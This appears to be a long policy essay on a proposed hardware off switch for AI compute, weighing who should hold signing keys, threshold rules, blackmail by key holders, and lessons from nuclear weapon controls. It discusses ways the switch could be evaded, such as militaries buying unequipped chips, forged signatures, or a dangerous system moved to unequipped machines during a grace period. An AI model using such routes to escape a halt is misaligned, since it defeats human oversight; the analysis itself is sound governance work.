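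In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have no data centres of its own to protect. It would probably be better at setting general policy than at judging an alarm within a week, and it could hold a key only if governments agreed to give it one.

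### What a new body gains and lacks

A treaty creating a new body could state exactly which machines that body may stop and on whose authority. The IAEA would first have to amend its Statute, and even then the new task would compete with its nuclear work.

A new body could also recruit people who understand advanced AI, although there aren't many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The treaty they propose would put some of these people out of work, which would make them easier to hire. But a switch held in reserve would leave the industry running, so the new body would have to compete with it on pay.

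Negotiation could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. WAICO's founders needed only a year, but they gave it no power to halt anything. The delay matters less because the hardware isn't ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the plans of Belfield, Ho, Al Ramiah and their colleagues all depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist to the necessary standard. Ansari adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment to the CNAS estimate of development time, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting existing chips will take one to two years once engineers have developed the security features, if governments are already tracking the chips. Diplomats who started now might therefore finish before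 the engineers, but this won't reassure anyone who expects superintelligence sooner.

A new body's lack of reputation is harder to make up for. The first time it withheld its signature, governments and markets would have no record by which to judge whether it was right. Scher and colleagues suggest building up in stages. The United States and China would begin with voluntary disclosures, then notify each other of large training runs and test methods of verification, and set up the formal institution only in the fourth of six stages. Its staff could earn a reputation for technical competence this way, but years of successful inspections would reveal much less about whether they would defy the United States or China in a crisis.

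The founders would also know whose data centres the rules would affect. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities sensitive for national security, and Scher and colleagues admit that unequal checks could damage the agreement if others thought them unfair. Existing bodies also favour their founders, as the Security Council veto shows. But diplomats wrote the IAEA's voting rules in 1956, when nobody could tailor them to protect a particular AI company. A government that wanted to add AI to the agency's work could try to change those rules, but it would have to do so openly and face resistance from members who benefit from them.

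If MIRI's Council held one of Buterin's three keys, its consensus rule would cause the same problem as the veto in the Security Council, with two vetoes instead of five. The fifteen-seat agency would avoid this problem, but only if the United States and China agreed to let a majority switch off their machines.

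## Can key holders with military ties be defined and excluded?

Buterin wanted at least one signer without military ties because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. He gives only brief evidence of the danger in *d/acc*, writing that military use of AI is advancing quickly in Ukraine and Gaza, and that militaries easily make mistakes and have done frightening things in biosecurity over the past half-century. The Soviet Union fits this description. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people.

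AI may not follow the same pattern. Soviet weapons scientists worked for the state, but private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in a company's own test. Armed forces might still take the biggest risks with these systems, since they work in secret and fear falling behind an enemy. But if the catastrophe is more likely to start inside a company, a signer's ties to the AI industry are a greater concern than its military ties.

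### Do governments exempt their own forces?

The claim about exemptions is easier to check, and it is largely right. *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used only for defence, military or national security work, whatever kind of organisation does it, so private contractors benefit as much as armies. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this exemption.

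*Recital 24*, an explanatory note to the EU's AI Act, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Under the recital, a company that sells the same system to an army and a police force must comply with the Act, but an army that uses a civilian system for military purposes does not have to. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the exemption for companies arguably conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption.

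The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote similar exemptions into the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that this exemption also covers every type of entity. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. This exclusion is weaker evidence for Buterin than it seems, because the organisation's Statute keeps it out of defence (European Commission, 2025). The treaty had 21 signatories by September 2026, including the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

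California law offers the best support for Buterin's point about companies that work closely with the military. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of such a risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The Pentagon could therefore exempt a company from part of the law by signing a conflicting contract with that company.

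Governments sometimes accept limits on their own forces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors verified that Russia and the United States had destroyed their declared stockpiles. But those governments had come to see little military value in chemical weapons, and they don't see AI that way.

### What the great powers have agreed

Diplomats have made little progress on military AI. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The declaration's 20 non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also encouraged countries to share information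 about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

The United States had endorsed an earlier, vaguer document from the same series of summits, so it has become less willing to sign. Bruun and colleagues record that it also voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but against the next one in December 2025, on which China abstained. The UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI deal only with non-military uses, so the UN body with the most AI expertise has no mandate to study the systems that worry Buterin most.

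In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of major military operations. The second commitment is much narrower, since an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

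Even on the broader reading, the understanding would do little to support an off switch. An army could comply by having one of its own officers approve each strike that an AI system recommended, while still letting the system become as powerful as its builders could make it. A key holder would be an outsider with the power to stop the system altogether, and neither government has accepted anything like that.

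Armies could also avoid the switch without breaking its rules. A universal signature prevents governments from exempting machines that contain the trusted chip, but they could let their armed forces buy machines without it. They would only have to add the AI Act's military exemption to the law that requires the chip. Because so few factories make advanced AI hardware, a separate production line for the military would be hard to hide. But inspectors would still have to check which machines ended up in military data centres, where access would be hardest to get.

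### What one non-military signer could do

Suppose two key holders have close military ties and want to keep the hardware running, even though one of their armies is developing a dangerous system. Under the unanimity rule, the third holder can stop the hardware by refusing to sign, which is what Buterin's condition achieves.

The condition reduces the risk of a failed halt but not the risk of an unwarranted one. A military-linked holder can still cause a halt, because the non-military holder's signature alone can't keep the hardware running.

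It also makes that one holder an obvious target. An army that already influences the other two only needs to bribe, deceive or threaten the third.

If all three holders had to be non-military, no holder with military ties could cause a halt, and an army that wanted to keep its machines running would have to persuade three independent bodies. But intelligence agencies might be the first to detect a dangerous project in another country, and they would then have to convince a civilian body to act on secret evidence. The great powers would also have less reason to join a scheme in which none of their own institutions held a key. The few bodies that qualified would probably share donors and expert advisers.

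### How close is too close?

Buterin does not define "non-military-affiliated". On the strictest reading, nobody would qualify, because every organisation relies on some state for protection and nearly every state has an army. A usable definition has to distinguish between kinds of tie. The most serious is legal subordination, where a military or defence ministry can give the body orders. A body can also depend on defence money, employ serving officers or staff on loan from defence agencies, exchange information with intelligence services, or rely on a state to protect its offices. The table applies these tests to six kinds of body, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the example of a national institute.

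| Body | Military orders | Defence money | Staff | Intelligence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross (ICRC) | No | Little; most comes from aid and foreign ministries | Some former officers | Keeps its findings confidential | Switzerland |
| IAEA | No | Some equipment and training | Some experts on loan from governments | Receives it from member states | Austria |
| UN Secretariat | No | Little | Serving officers in its peacekeeping department | Receives it from member states | Mainly the United States |
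| National AI security institute | No, but ministers direct it | Mainly a civilian ministry | Works with defence scientists | Close ties | Its own government |
| University | Rarely | From none to a great deal | Varies | Varies | Its host state |
| Company with defence contracts | Not usually | Yes | Often has staff with security clearances | Often | Its host state |

An organization's name is a poor guide to how it would score on military ties. The University of California has helped run Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, since 1943. Los Alamos also trains IAEA inspectors to measure nuclear material. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

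The non-military holder's main job is to refuse when soldiers want to continue, so any body that a military can command should be ineligible. Heavy dependence on defence money should also rule a body out, because the funder could threaten to stop paying. Britain's institute is harder to classify. It belongs to a civilian ministry, but it works with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and with a cyber security centre that is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It should be excluded because the government that directs it also directs the army and could tell the institute to keep signing, so the definition should cover more than orders from a defence ministry.

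Staff ties call for a narrower rule. The UN Secretariat needs military officers to run peacekeeping missions, but they don't need to be involved with the key. The UN learned to be careful about such ties from its weapons inspections in Iraq. UNSCOM, the commission that ran the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, relied on experts whom governments lent and paid. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN directly employed the staff of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, whose head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors.

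A key holder could adopt the same rule. If it refused all intelligence, it might never hear about a secret military project. If it relied on one country's intelligence, that country could decide what the key holder saw. The key holder would need several sources and enough experts to check them.

The ICRC qualifies on these tests, and the IAEA probably would if it kept staff on loan away from the key. The UN Secretariat could qualify only by separating the key from its peacekeeping work. Universities would need to be checked individually, while a national institute or a company with substantial defence contracts would fail. But governments would argue about the definition with particular candidates in mind. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, would give the United States grounds to object to almost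 any Chinese candidate. China could make a similar objection to American candidates.

### Civilian control of the atomic bomb

A body can pass the tests when it receives its key and acquire military ties later. It can also be civilian in form but do military work from the start, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. The army had built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and many scientists opposed leaving it in charge afterwards. Congress responded with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the whole atomic programme to the commission. The president appointed its five civilian members with the Senate's consent.

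The military kept a formal role. The Commission had to consult a military liaison committee, and the law required a member of the armed forces to head its weapons division. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. This resembles the weekly signature, because production would have become unlawful if the president had stopped renewing consent. But presidents kept renewing it, and the US stockpile grew from about a dozen weapons in 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

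Civilian control did have some effect. In 1948 President Truman refused a military request for custody of the bombs, and the following year a majority of the commissioners opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. But they could only advise him, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

A key holder would have that power, provided no president or minister could overrule it. But the Commission's history suggests that appointing civilians is not enough when their institution exists partly to serve the military. The rules for a key holder should bar it from military work, and an outside body should regularly check it for military ties. Otherwise, a holder that began by testing AI for safety could end up helping an army develop it.

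### Protecting a key without an army

A key holder with no links to armed force could not send troops to shut down a data centre, and it might be unable to stop soldiers from seizing its key. Under Buterin's design, the holder doesn't need troops to enforce a shutdown because the hardware stops when the signatures run out. He also suggests random inspections to verify that the hardware is in place. But inspectors can't force their way into a military base, and an army with its own engineers is better able than most owners to tamper with the chips. Governments would still have to pressure any country that kept inspectors out.

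The hardware does not protect the key, and soldiers who copied the key could prevent a halt by signing in the holder's name. Publishing signatures on a blockchain would let the holder detect a forged approval, but the chips would still accept it. The public key in Petrie's chips is permanent, so the holder could not cancel a stolen key unless the chips also contained a spare.

The holder could make theft much harder by dividing its key among, say, five custodians in different countries and requiring at least three of them to cooperate to produce a signature. Soldiers who raided one office couldn't produce a signature with what they found there. This would probably protect the key better than relying on a friendly army, which could keep foreign thieves out but could also take the key itself.

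## How many keys should there be, and how many should it take to halt?

Buterin's unanimity rule (3-of-3) is one of many possible threshold rules. Under an m-of-n rule, the hardware keeps running as long as any m of the n keyholders sign, so it takes n − m + 1 refusals to halt it.

### Accidents and captured holders

Suppose each holder has a probability p of accidentally failing to sign in any given week, perhaps because of a power cut or a lost access card, and that these failures are independent. Three holders must provide 156 signatures a year, and under the unanimity rule a single missing signature causes a halt. The chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^156, or about 14% if p is 0.001.

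A holder with that value of p misses one week about every nineteen years. That standard is demanding but probably achievable. If a body divides its key among five officials, any three of whom can sign, and each official is unavailable one week in twenty, the body will miss about 0.12% of weeks.

With a 2-of-3 rule, an accidental halt requires at least two holders to fail in the same week. The chance of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million per week, which comes to 0.016% over a year. Accidental halts become roughly 900 times rarer.

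In a real emergency, the unanimity rule has the advantage instead. Let q be the probability that a given holder has been captured and would keep signing despite the danger. Under the unanimity rule, the halt fails only if all three holders are captured, which has probability q³, or 0.8% if q is 0.2. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the halt fails if at least two are captured, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or 10.4% for the same q.

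Which rule is better therefore depends on how often the world would need the switch and how bad each failure would be. If the chance of a real emergency is 1% a year, unanimity is better on these figures only when a failed halt would do at least 150 times as much damage as an accidental one. People who expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone will readily accept that ratio, but those who expect something like a very bad cyberattack may not.

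Adding holders can reduce both risks at once. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that a common cause makes every holder sign.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to halt | Accidental halt in a year | Failed halt in an emergency | Failed halt with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5.1% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.016% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
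| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

On these numbers, 4-of-5 is better than Buterin's 3-of-3 rule in every respect. But the comparison depends on q, which should cover honest mistakes as well as capture, since a holder that doesn't recognise the danger will also sign. The two rules are equally likely to fail in an emergency when q is 25%. Above that, 3-of-3 is safer, because only one holder has to refuse to sign, while 4-of-5 needs two to refuse. If the evidence were ambiguous and each holder had a 60% chance of signing anyway, the halt would fail 22% of the time under 3-of-3 and 34% under 4-of-5. The case for letting a single body stop everything is therefore strongest when the warning signs are hard to read.

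All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature. In July 2026, an AI model found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, and its designers then withdrew the scheme.

### When one cause reaches every holder

*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation for a different purpose. Many rollups, which are add-on networks that process Ethereum transactions more cheaply than the main blockchain, have a "security council" that can override the software if it goes wrong. Buterin assumes that each council member has an independent 10% chance of being broken. A council that acts on four votes out of seven then fails 0.27% of the time. If it needs six votes out of eight, the chance that broken members can force through a wrong result falls to about 0.002%, but the chance that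 the council cannot act when it should rises to 3.8%. The model treats signing the wrong thing and failing to sign as a single fault. An off switch needs a separate probability for each, because one keeps dangerous hardware running and the other stops harmless hardware.

He also warns that the assumption of independence is wrong, since council members could collude, or one attacker could coerce or hack them all. For the off switch, let c be the probability that a single cause, such as pressure from one state, makes every holder sign in an emergency. The chance of a failed halt becomes c + (1 − c)F, where F is the chance calculated by assuming that holders are captured independently. Adding keys reduces F but does not change c. With c at 5%, going from three holders to seven lowers the chance of a failed halt by less than half a percentage point.

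The UN trio of the Secretary-General, the IAEA and the ITU would have a large c, because the same governments fund all three. So would any group that relied on a single source of expertise. Accidents can have common causes too. If a software fault or a blockchain outage had a 1% chance each year of blocking every signature, an accidental halt under 2-of-3 would be about sixty times more likely than the table shows.

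The rollup rules Buterin describes deal with this partly by requiring that at least three of the eight council members, enough to block a six-vote decision, come from outside the organisation that runs the network. Similarly, the off switch would need enough holders beyond each state's reach to cause a halt. Under 3-of-3 this means one holder that Washington cannot pressure and one that Beijing cannot, and a single body could satisfy both conditions. Under 4-of-5 it means two of each. It was hard to find even one plausible candidate among existing institutions, so the improvement the table shows for larger groups may not be achievable in practice.

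### What a holder could demand

So far the holders have stopped the hardware only by accident or because they saw a danger. A holder might also stop it, or threaten to, in order to get something. Let D be what a week's halt would cost everyone else, and d what it would cost the holder and its sponsors. Other countries would be better off paying any amount less than D than suffering the halt. If the two sides divided the gains from avoiding it equally, the holder would receive (D − d)/2. If D were $10 billion and d were $500 million (invented figures), the holder would receive $4.75 billion for one week's signature. The holder could also demand something other than money, such as the end of a trade embargo or the release of a prisoner.

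This is holdout power, and under the unanimity rule all three holders have it. It would grow even if the rule stayed the same, because D rises as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI. Under 2-of-3, no single holder has much holdout power. If one demanded a concession, the other two could sign without that holder, so blackmail would require two holders working together.

Requiring all three holders to agree to keep a system running has an advantage. Somebody who wants to keep a dangerous system running must bribe or frighten all three, and each can hold out for a high price. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that person needs only two and can play the three off against one another.

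A holder that threatens to halt compute unless it is paid may not be believed. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) studied a threatener that can carry out its threat only once and cannot bind itself in advance, either to act if the victim refuses or to hold back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener at all, the victim can safely refuse, because the threatener then has no reason to go through with it. On this reasoning, a holder whose sponsor runs large data centres should get nothing by threatening a halt.

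The result changes if the threatener would gain from carrying out its threat, as a government might if it was losing the AI race and wanted its rivals to stop. Shavell and Spier find that when both sides know how many rounds remain, the victim pays nothing and the threatener acts. When there is no fixed end, the victim can keep making payments, and the threatener holds back because it expects the next one. A holder that signs every week with no end date is in the second situation. A single concession would not settle the matter, because the holder could make another demand a week later.

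*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the aggressor, as long as the aggressor can carry it out a little at a time. In the model, the aggressor takes a visible action that has a small probability r of starting a war. If no war follows, the victim has learned that the aggressor is serious. Taking the risk is worthwhile if (1 − r)b is at least rc, where b is the stream of payments the aggressor expects and c is the continuing loss it would suffer from war. When r is 1%, payments worth about 1% of that loss are enough.

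Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had secret letters about a French plan to invade England. Publishing them all would have embarrassed Louis XV but also ruined d'Eon, so the king did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a few fragments in a pamphlet, and received an allowance and permission to stay in England.

Schwarz and Sonin add that the same logic applies when a blackmailer can spread the harm over time. A weekly signature makes this easy. A holder could sign a few minutes before the deadline, or let the hardware stop for one day and blame a server. It would suffer only a little of the damage itself, and it could do the same again. If the switch could be used only once and the halt then lasted two years, it would be less useful for blackmail, though more frightening to own. The models show only what is possible, since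 they also allow outcomes in which the victim never gives in. But they give good reason to doubt that a holder's own losses would deter it from blackmail.

### How Hungary used a renewal deadline

The European Union has used a slower version of the unanimity rule. Its sanctions on Russia would lapse every six months unless all 27 members agreed to renew them. According to The Irish Times' *EU bypasses Orban veto on plan to fund Ukraine loan* (2025), Hungary under Viktor Orbán repeatedly threatened to block the renewal and backed down each time. In March 2025 it dropped its veto less than 48 hours before the measures against more than 2,400 people and organisations were due to expire (Liboreiro, 2025).

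Hungary did win some concessions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025) describes three Hungarian vetoes in a single week and a request to remove several people from the sanctions list, including Russia's sports minister and a sister of the mining tycoon Alisher Usmanov. The other governments eventually agreed. The concessions were small compared with the value of the sanctions, which suggests that the formula (D − d)/2 overestimates what a holdout can obtain when it needs its partners' goodwill in other matters. But Hungary had only two opportunities a year to hold out, while a key holder would have 52.

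When more was at stake, the other members found a way around the veto. Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house, held about €193 billion of frozen Russian money, according to Fortune (2025), and if the freeze had lapsed, Russia's central bank could have taken its assets back. On 12 December 2025 the EU immobilised those assets under Article 122 of one of its treaties, which requires only a qualified majority, so the freeze no longer needed unanimous renewals (analysed by SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute). The EU could do this because its treaties contained a second legal route, which a chip that accepts only three signatures would lack unless its designers included one.

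### Veto players and the Polish parliament

The political science paper *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or group that has to agree before the status quo can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the harder it is to change anything. Under a 3-of-3 rule every keyholder is a veto player, whereas under 2-of-3 it takes two of them to block a halt.

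Most laws stay in force when politicians can't agree on new ones, but a signature expires, so the hardware stops if the holders disagree. A review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, criticises Tsebelis for neglecting this "reversion point", the outcome when there is no agreement. The reversion point is central to a 1978 bargaining model by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in which the worse that outcome is for voters, the worse the terms they will accept from whoever makes the final offer. If all three holders must sign, the last to sign makes something close to a final offer, so each has a reason to wait.

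Tsebelis also shows that some veto players make no difference. If one player's preferences lie between those of two others, it will accept any change that both of them prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". This is a problem for plans that give one key to a body close to the United States, another to a body close to China, and the third to a neutral body somewhere between them. When the first two were content to keep the compute running, the neutral one usually would be too, so its key would add only another server that might fail. The neutral body is useful only if it cares about something the other two neglect, such as the chance that both countries' AI projects are dangerous.

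The best-known index of voting power, published by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954, is misleading here. It measures how often each voter turns a losing group into a winning one, over every order in which voters might join. Three equal holders therefore get a third each under both 2-of-3 and 3-of-3. James Coleman's "power to prevent action", from 1971, is more informative. It measures the share of groups able to keep the hardware running that could not do so without a given holder. That share is 100% under 3-of-3, 67% under 4-of-5 and 50% under 2-of-3.

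Even these figures understate the difference, because they count every combination of signers equally, when in an ordinary week nearly everyone signs. If each of the other holders signs with probability 0.999, a given holder's signature decides the outcome in 99.8% of weeks under 3-of-3, 0.4% under 4-of-5 and 0.2% under 2-of-3. When every holder must sign, a blackmailer can count on having a deciding signature and can choose when to withhold it.

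The best-known historical warning is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. Earlier objections had struck down individual laws, but the later rule treated a session's laws as a whole, so a deputy who opposed one measure, or had been bribed to oppose it, could cancel them all. A universal signature works the same way, because a holder that objects to one AI system has to stop every machine.

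Foreign governments soon saw that they could exploit the veto in Poland's parliament. Between 1697 and 1763 vetoes ended 28 sessions, and historians attribute eleven of these to Russia and seven each to Prussia and France. Only one session between 1734 and 1763 passed legislation. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia and Prussia took more of Poland's territory two years later, and by 1795 the country had ceased to exist. The veto's defenders valued it as a protection against royal tyranny, and it did help limit the power of the Polish kings. Likewise, a key holder's veto protects everyone against two colluding holders, but outsiders can buy it for their own purposes.

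But the comparison with the Sejm makes unanimity look worse than it is, because the Sejm had about 170 deputies. If a foreign power has a 2% chance of bribing any given deputy, it has about a 97% chance of bribing at least one. With three key holders, the chance is about 6%. Three institutions are also much easier to watch than 170 deputies. Unanimity becomes more dangerous as the group grows, so a scheme with seven or nine holders should not require all of them to sign.

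### Changing the rule without losing the switch

Accidental halts are the easiest problem to reduce. Suppose that holders still sign every week but each signature lasts for two weeks. The hardware then stops only if some holder misses two weeks in a row. If the misses are independent, the yearly risk under 3-of-3 falls from 14% to about 0.016%, the same as under 2-of-3, and every holder can still halt the machines alone. Real faults sometimes last longer than a week, so the true figure would be higher. A deliberate halt would also take longer. After a holder decided to stop, the machines would run for another one to two weeks, instead of at most one. That delay would be acceptable if the danger grew over months, but far too long if an AI system was already spreading between data centres.

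A grace period, during which chips run slowly after their authorisation lapses, would give engineers a similar margin and let hospitals move their work elsewhere. It would also give the operators of a dangerous system a few days' warning to move it to unequipped machines. It would make extortion easier too, because the holder could alarm everyone by starting the countdown while losing almost nothing. Starting the countdown is the kind of small, repeatable step that works in Schwarz and Sonin's model.

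Splitting a key among several officials inside each body makes theft and accidents less likely, but it doesn't change the number of bodies with a veto. It can even create new holdouts, because if any three of five officials can sign, three who refuse can stop the world's AI against their own organisation's wishes. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't compromise every batch. That would undermine Buterin's main safeguard, because a holder could then stop one batch and leave another running, for example to exempt an army that had bought most of its chips from a single batch.

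Institutions also disappear. If one of three holders dissolved and its key was lost, the unanimity rule would stop the equipped hardware permanently. Under a threshold rule, the hardware could keep running, but it would need a larger share of the remaining holders. Tsebelis describes the same effect in the European Parliament, where a proposal that needs an absolute majority of all members needs two-thirds of those present when a quarter are absent. A 4-of-5 scheme that lost one holder would become 4-of-4, and its yearly risk of an accidental halt would rise from 0.05% to about 19%, which is higher than under Buterin's original rule.

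The scheme therefore needs a way to replace a holder. Because the public keys in Petrie's chips are permanent, the manufacturer would have to include spare keys from the start, and somebody would have to decide when to activate one.

The rule for replacing a key holder could change the voting rule. If two holders could replace the third at once, they could do so whenever it refused to sign, and 3-of-3 would in effect become 2-of-3. If they needed its consent, they couldn't remove a holder that a government had seized. A possible compromise is to delay replacement. With a six-month delay, an honest holder could halt the hardware for up to six months against the others' wishes by refusing to sign, but so could a blackmailer. A two-year delay would allow Buterin's full pause, but it would also leave a blackmailer with nearly all of their power.

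It may be better to set different thresholds for short and long halts. In the same 2025 article, Buterin considers the objection that six of a council's eight members might not sign quickly enough to fix a serious bug. He proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals of users' money for one or two weeks, which would give the rest time to act. *Stage 1 requirements update*, by the rollup monitoring group L2BEAT, describes an existing family of networks, the Superchain, with a centralised pause that expires by itself, while only the security council can change the software. Another network, Arbitrum One, requires a majority of its council for any pause.

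For AI hardware, the rule might let any one holder cause a two-week halt, after which two signatures would be enough to restart. On the earlier figures, capture would prevent the initial halt only 0.8% of the time, as under 3-of-3, but would cut a necessary halt short 10.4% of the time, as under 2-of-3. An extortionist could threaten two weeks of disruption instead of two years. The rule would also have to limit solo halts, perhaps to one a year, so that a holder couldn't stop the hardware again as soon as it restarted.

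A lifetime limit would be a better defence against blackmail than a yearly one. Schwarz and Sonin note that when a blackmailer can inflict harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing in equilibrium. The last threat is not worth carrying out if doing so would hurt the blackmailer at all, so the victim can ignore it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier threat. A lifetime limit wouldn't stop a holder that wanted the halt itself, and a holder that had used up its allowance on false alarms could not act alone against a real danger.

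The two-week rule would be hardest on a holder that was right but could not prove it. It would have two weeks to persuade at least one other holder, rather than being able to withhold its signature indefinitely.

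## What do shared controls over nuclear weapons and the internet's root key show?

Calculations about shared keys assume that the locks work and that people follow the rules for using them. Governments have tested both assumptions on nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and engineers have tested them since 2010 on the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's naming system.

### Always and never

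In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the central problem of nuclear control as an "always/never dilemma". Leaders want a weapon to always work when they order its use and never go off otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose commanders died before they could send the code.

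An off switch poses the same dilemma as a nuclear weapon. It must always halt AI compute when a halt is warranted and never halt it otherwise.

The two-person rule is one of the simplest nuclear safeguards. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch equipment, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an American missile control centre, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both keys.

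The rule protects better against traitors than against several people being careless at once. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. Several teams failed to make the required checks, and the bomber flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone discovered the mistake.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a weapon. The United States developed these locks after inspectors visited allied bases around 1960. At one base they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons, and one young American guard with a carbine. President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962).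 The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops among those the locks should stop, but says concern about allies was the original motivation.

The earliest locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The designers decided early on to make weapons that stop working if someone tries to get around the lock, rather than attempt an indestructible lock. Only the factory can repair a weapon disabled this way. Petrie's plan to scatter thousands of security blocks across a chip follows similar reasoning, since it makes the lock hard to separate from the chip.

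The armed forces resisted the locks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use. In 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years kept the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that crews would always have it. The Air Force has denied this. Data-centre operators would have a similar reason to weaken a lock, because their customers pay them to keep machines running.

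Scott Sagan, another political scientist, searched military archives for accidents that the safeguards should have prevented, and describes several in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder (probably a bear) climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was a safety device, but faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned it into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. During the same crisis, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert before it had finished the second control centre that its own rules required for a launch.

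Sagan later argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, because each guard may relax and rely on the others. This is a problem for Buterin's scheme even though one refusal is enough to stop the hardware. If three bodies see the same ambiguous warning, each might sign because it believes that another body is better informed and would refuse if the danger were real.

### Dual keys and sole authority

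Britain and the United States could each veto the launch of the Thor missiles stationed in eastern England from 1958 to 1963. Britain owned the 60 missiles and the Royal Air Force crewed them, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch by telling its officer not to turn the key. In peacetime, neither had much to fear from the other's veto, because a refusal only kept the missile on the ground.

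NATO has a looser form of shared control today. The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, guards them and controls their codes, but in wartime pilots from countries such as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands could drop some of them. According to NATO, such a mission would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. A host country can refuse to fly, but its veto covers only its own aircraft. The United States could still use its submarines, missiles and bombers, whereas any one holder under Buterin's unanimity rule could stop everybody.

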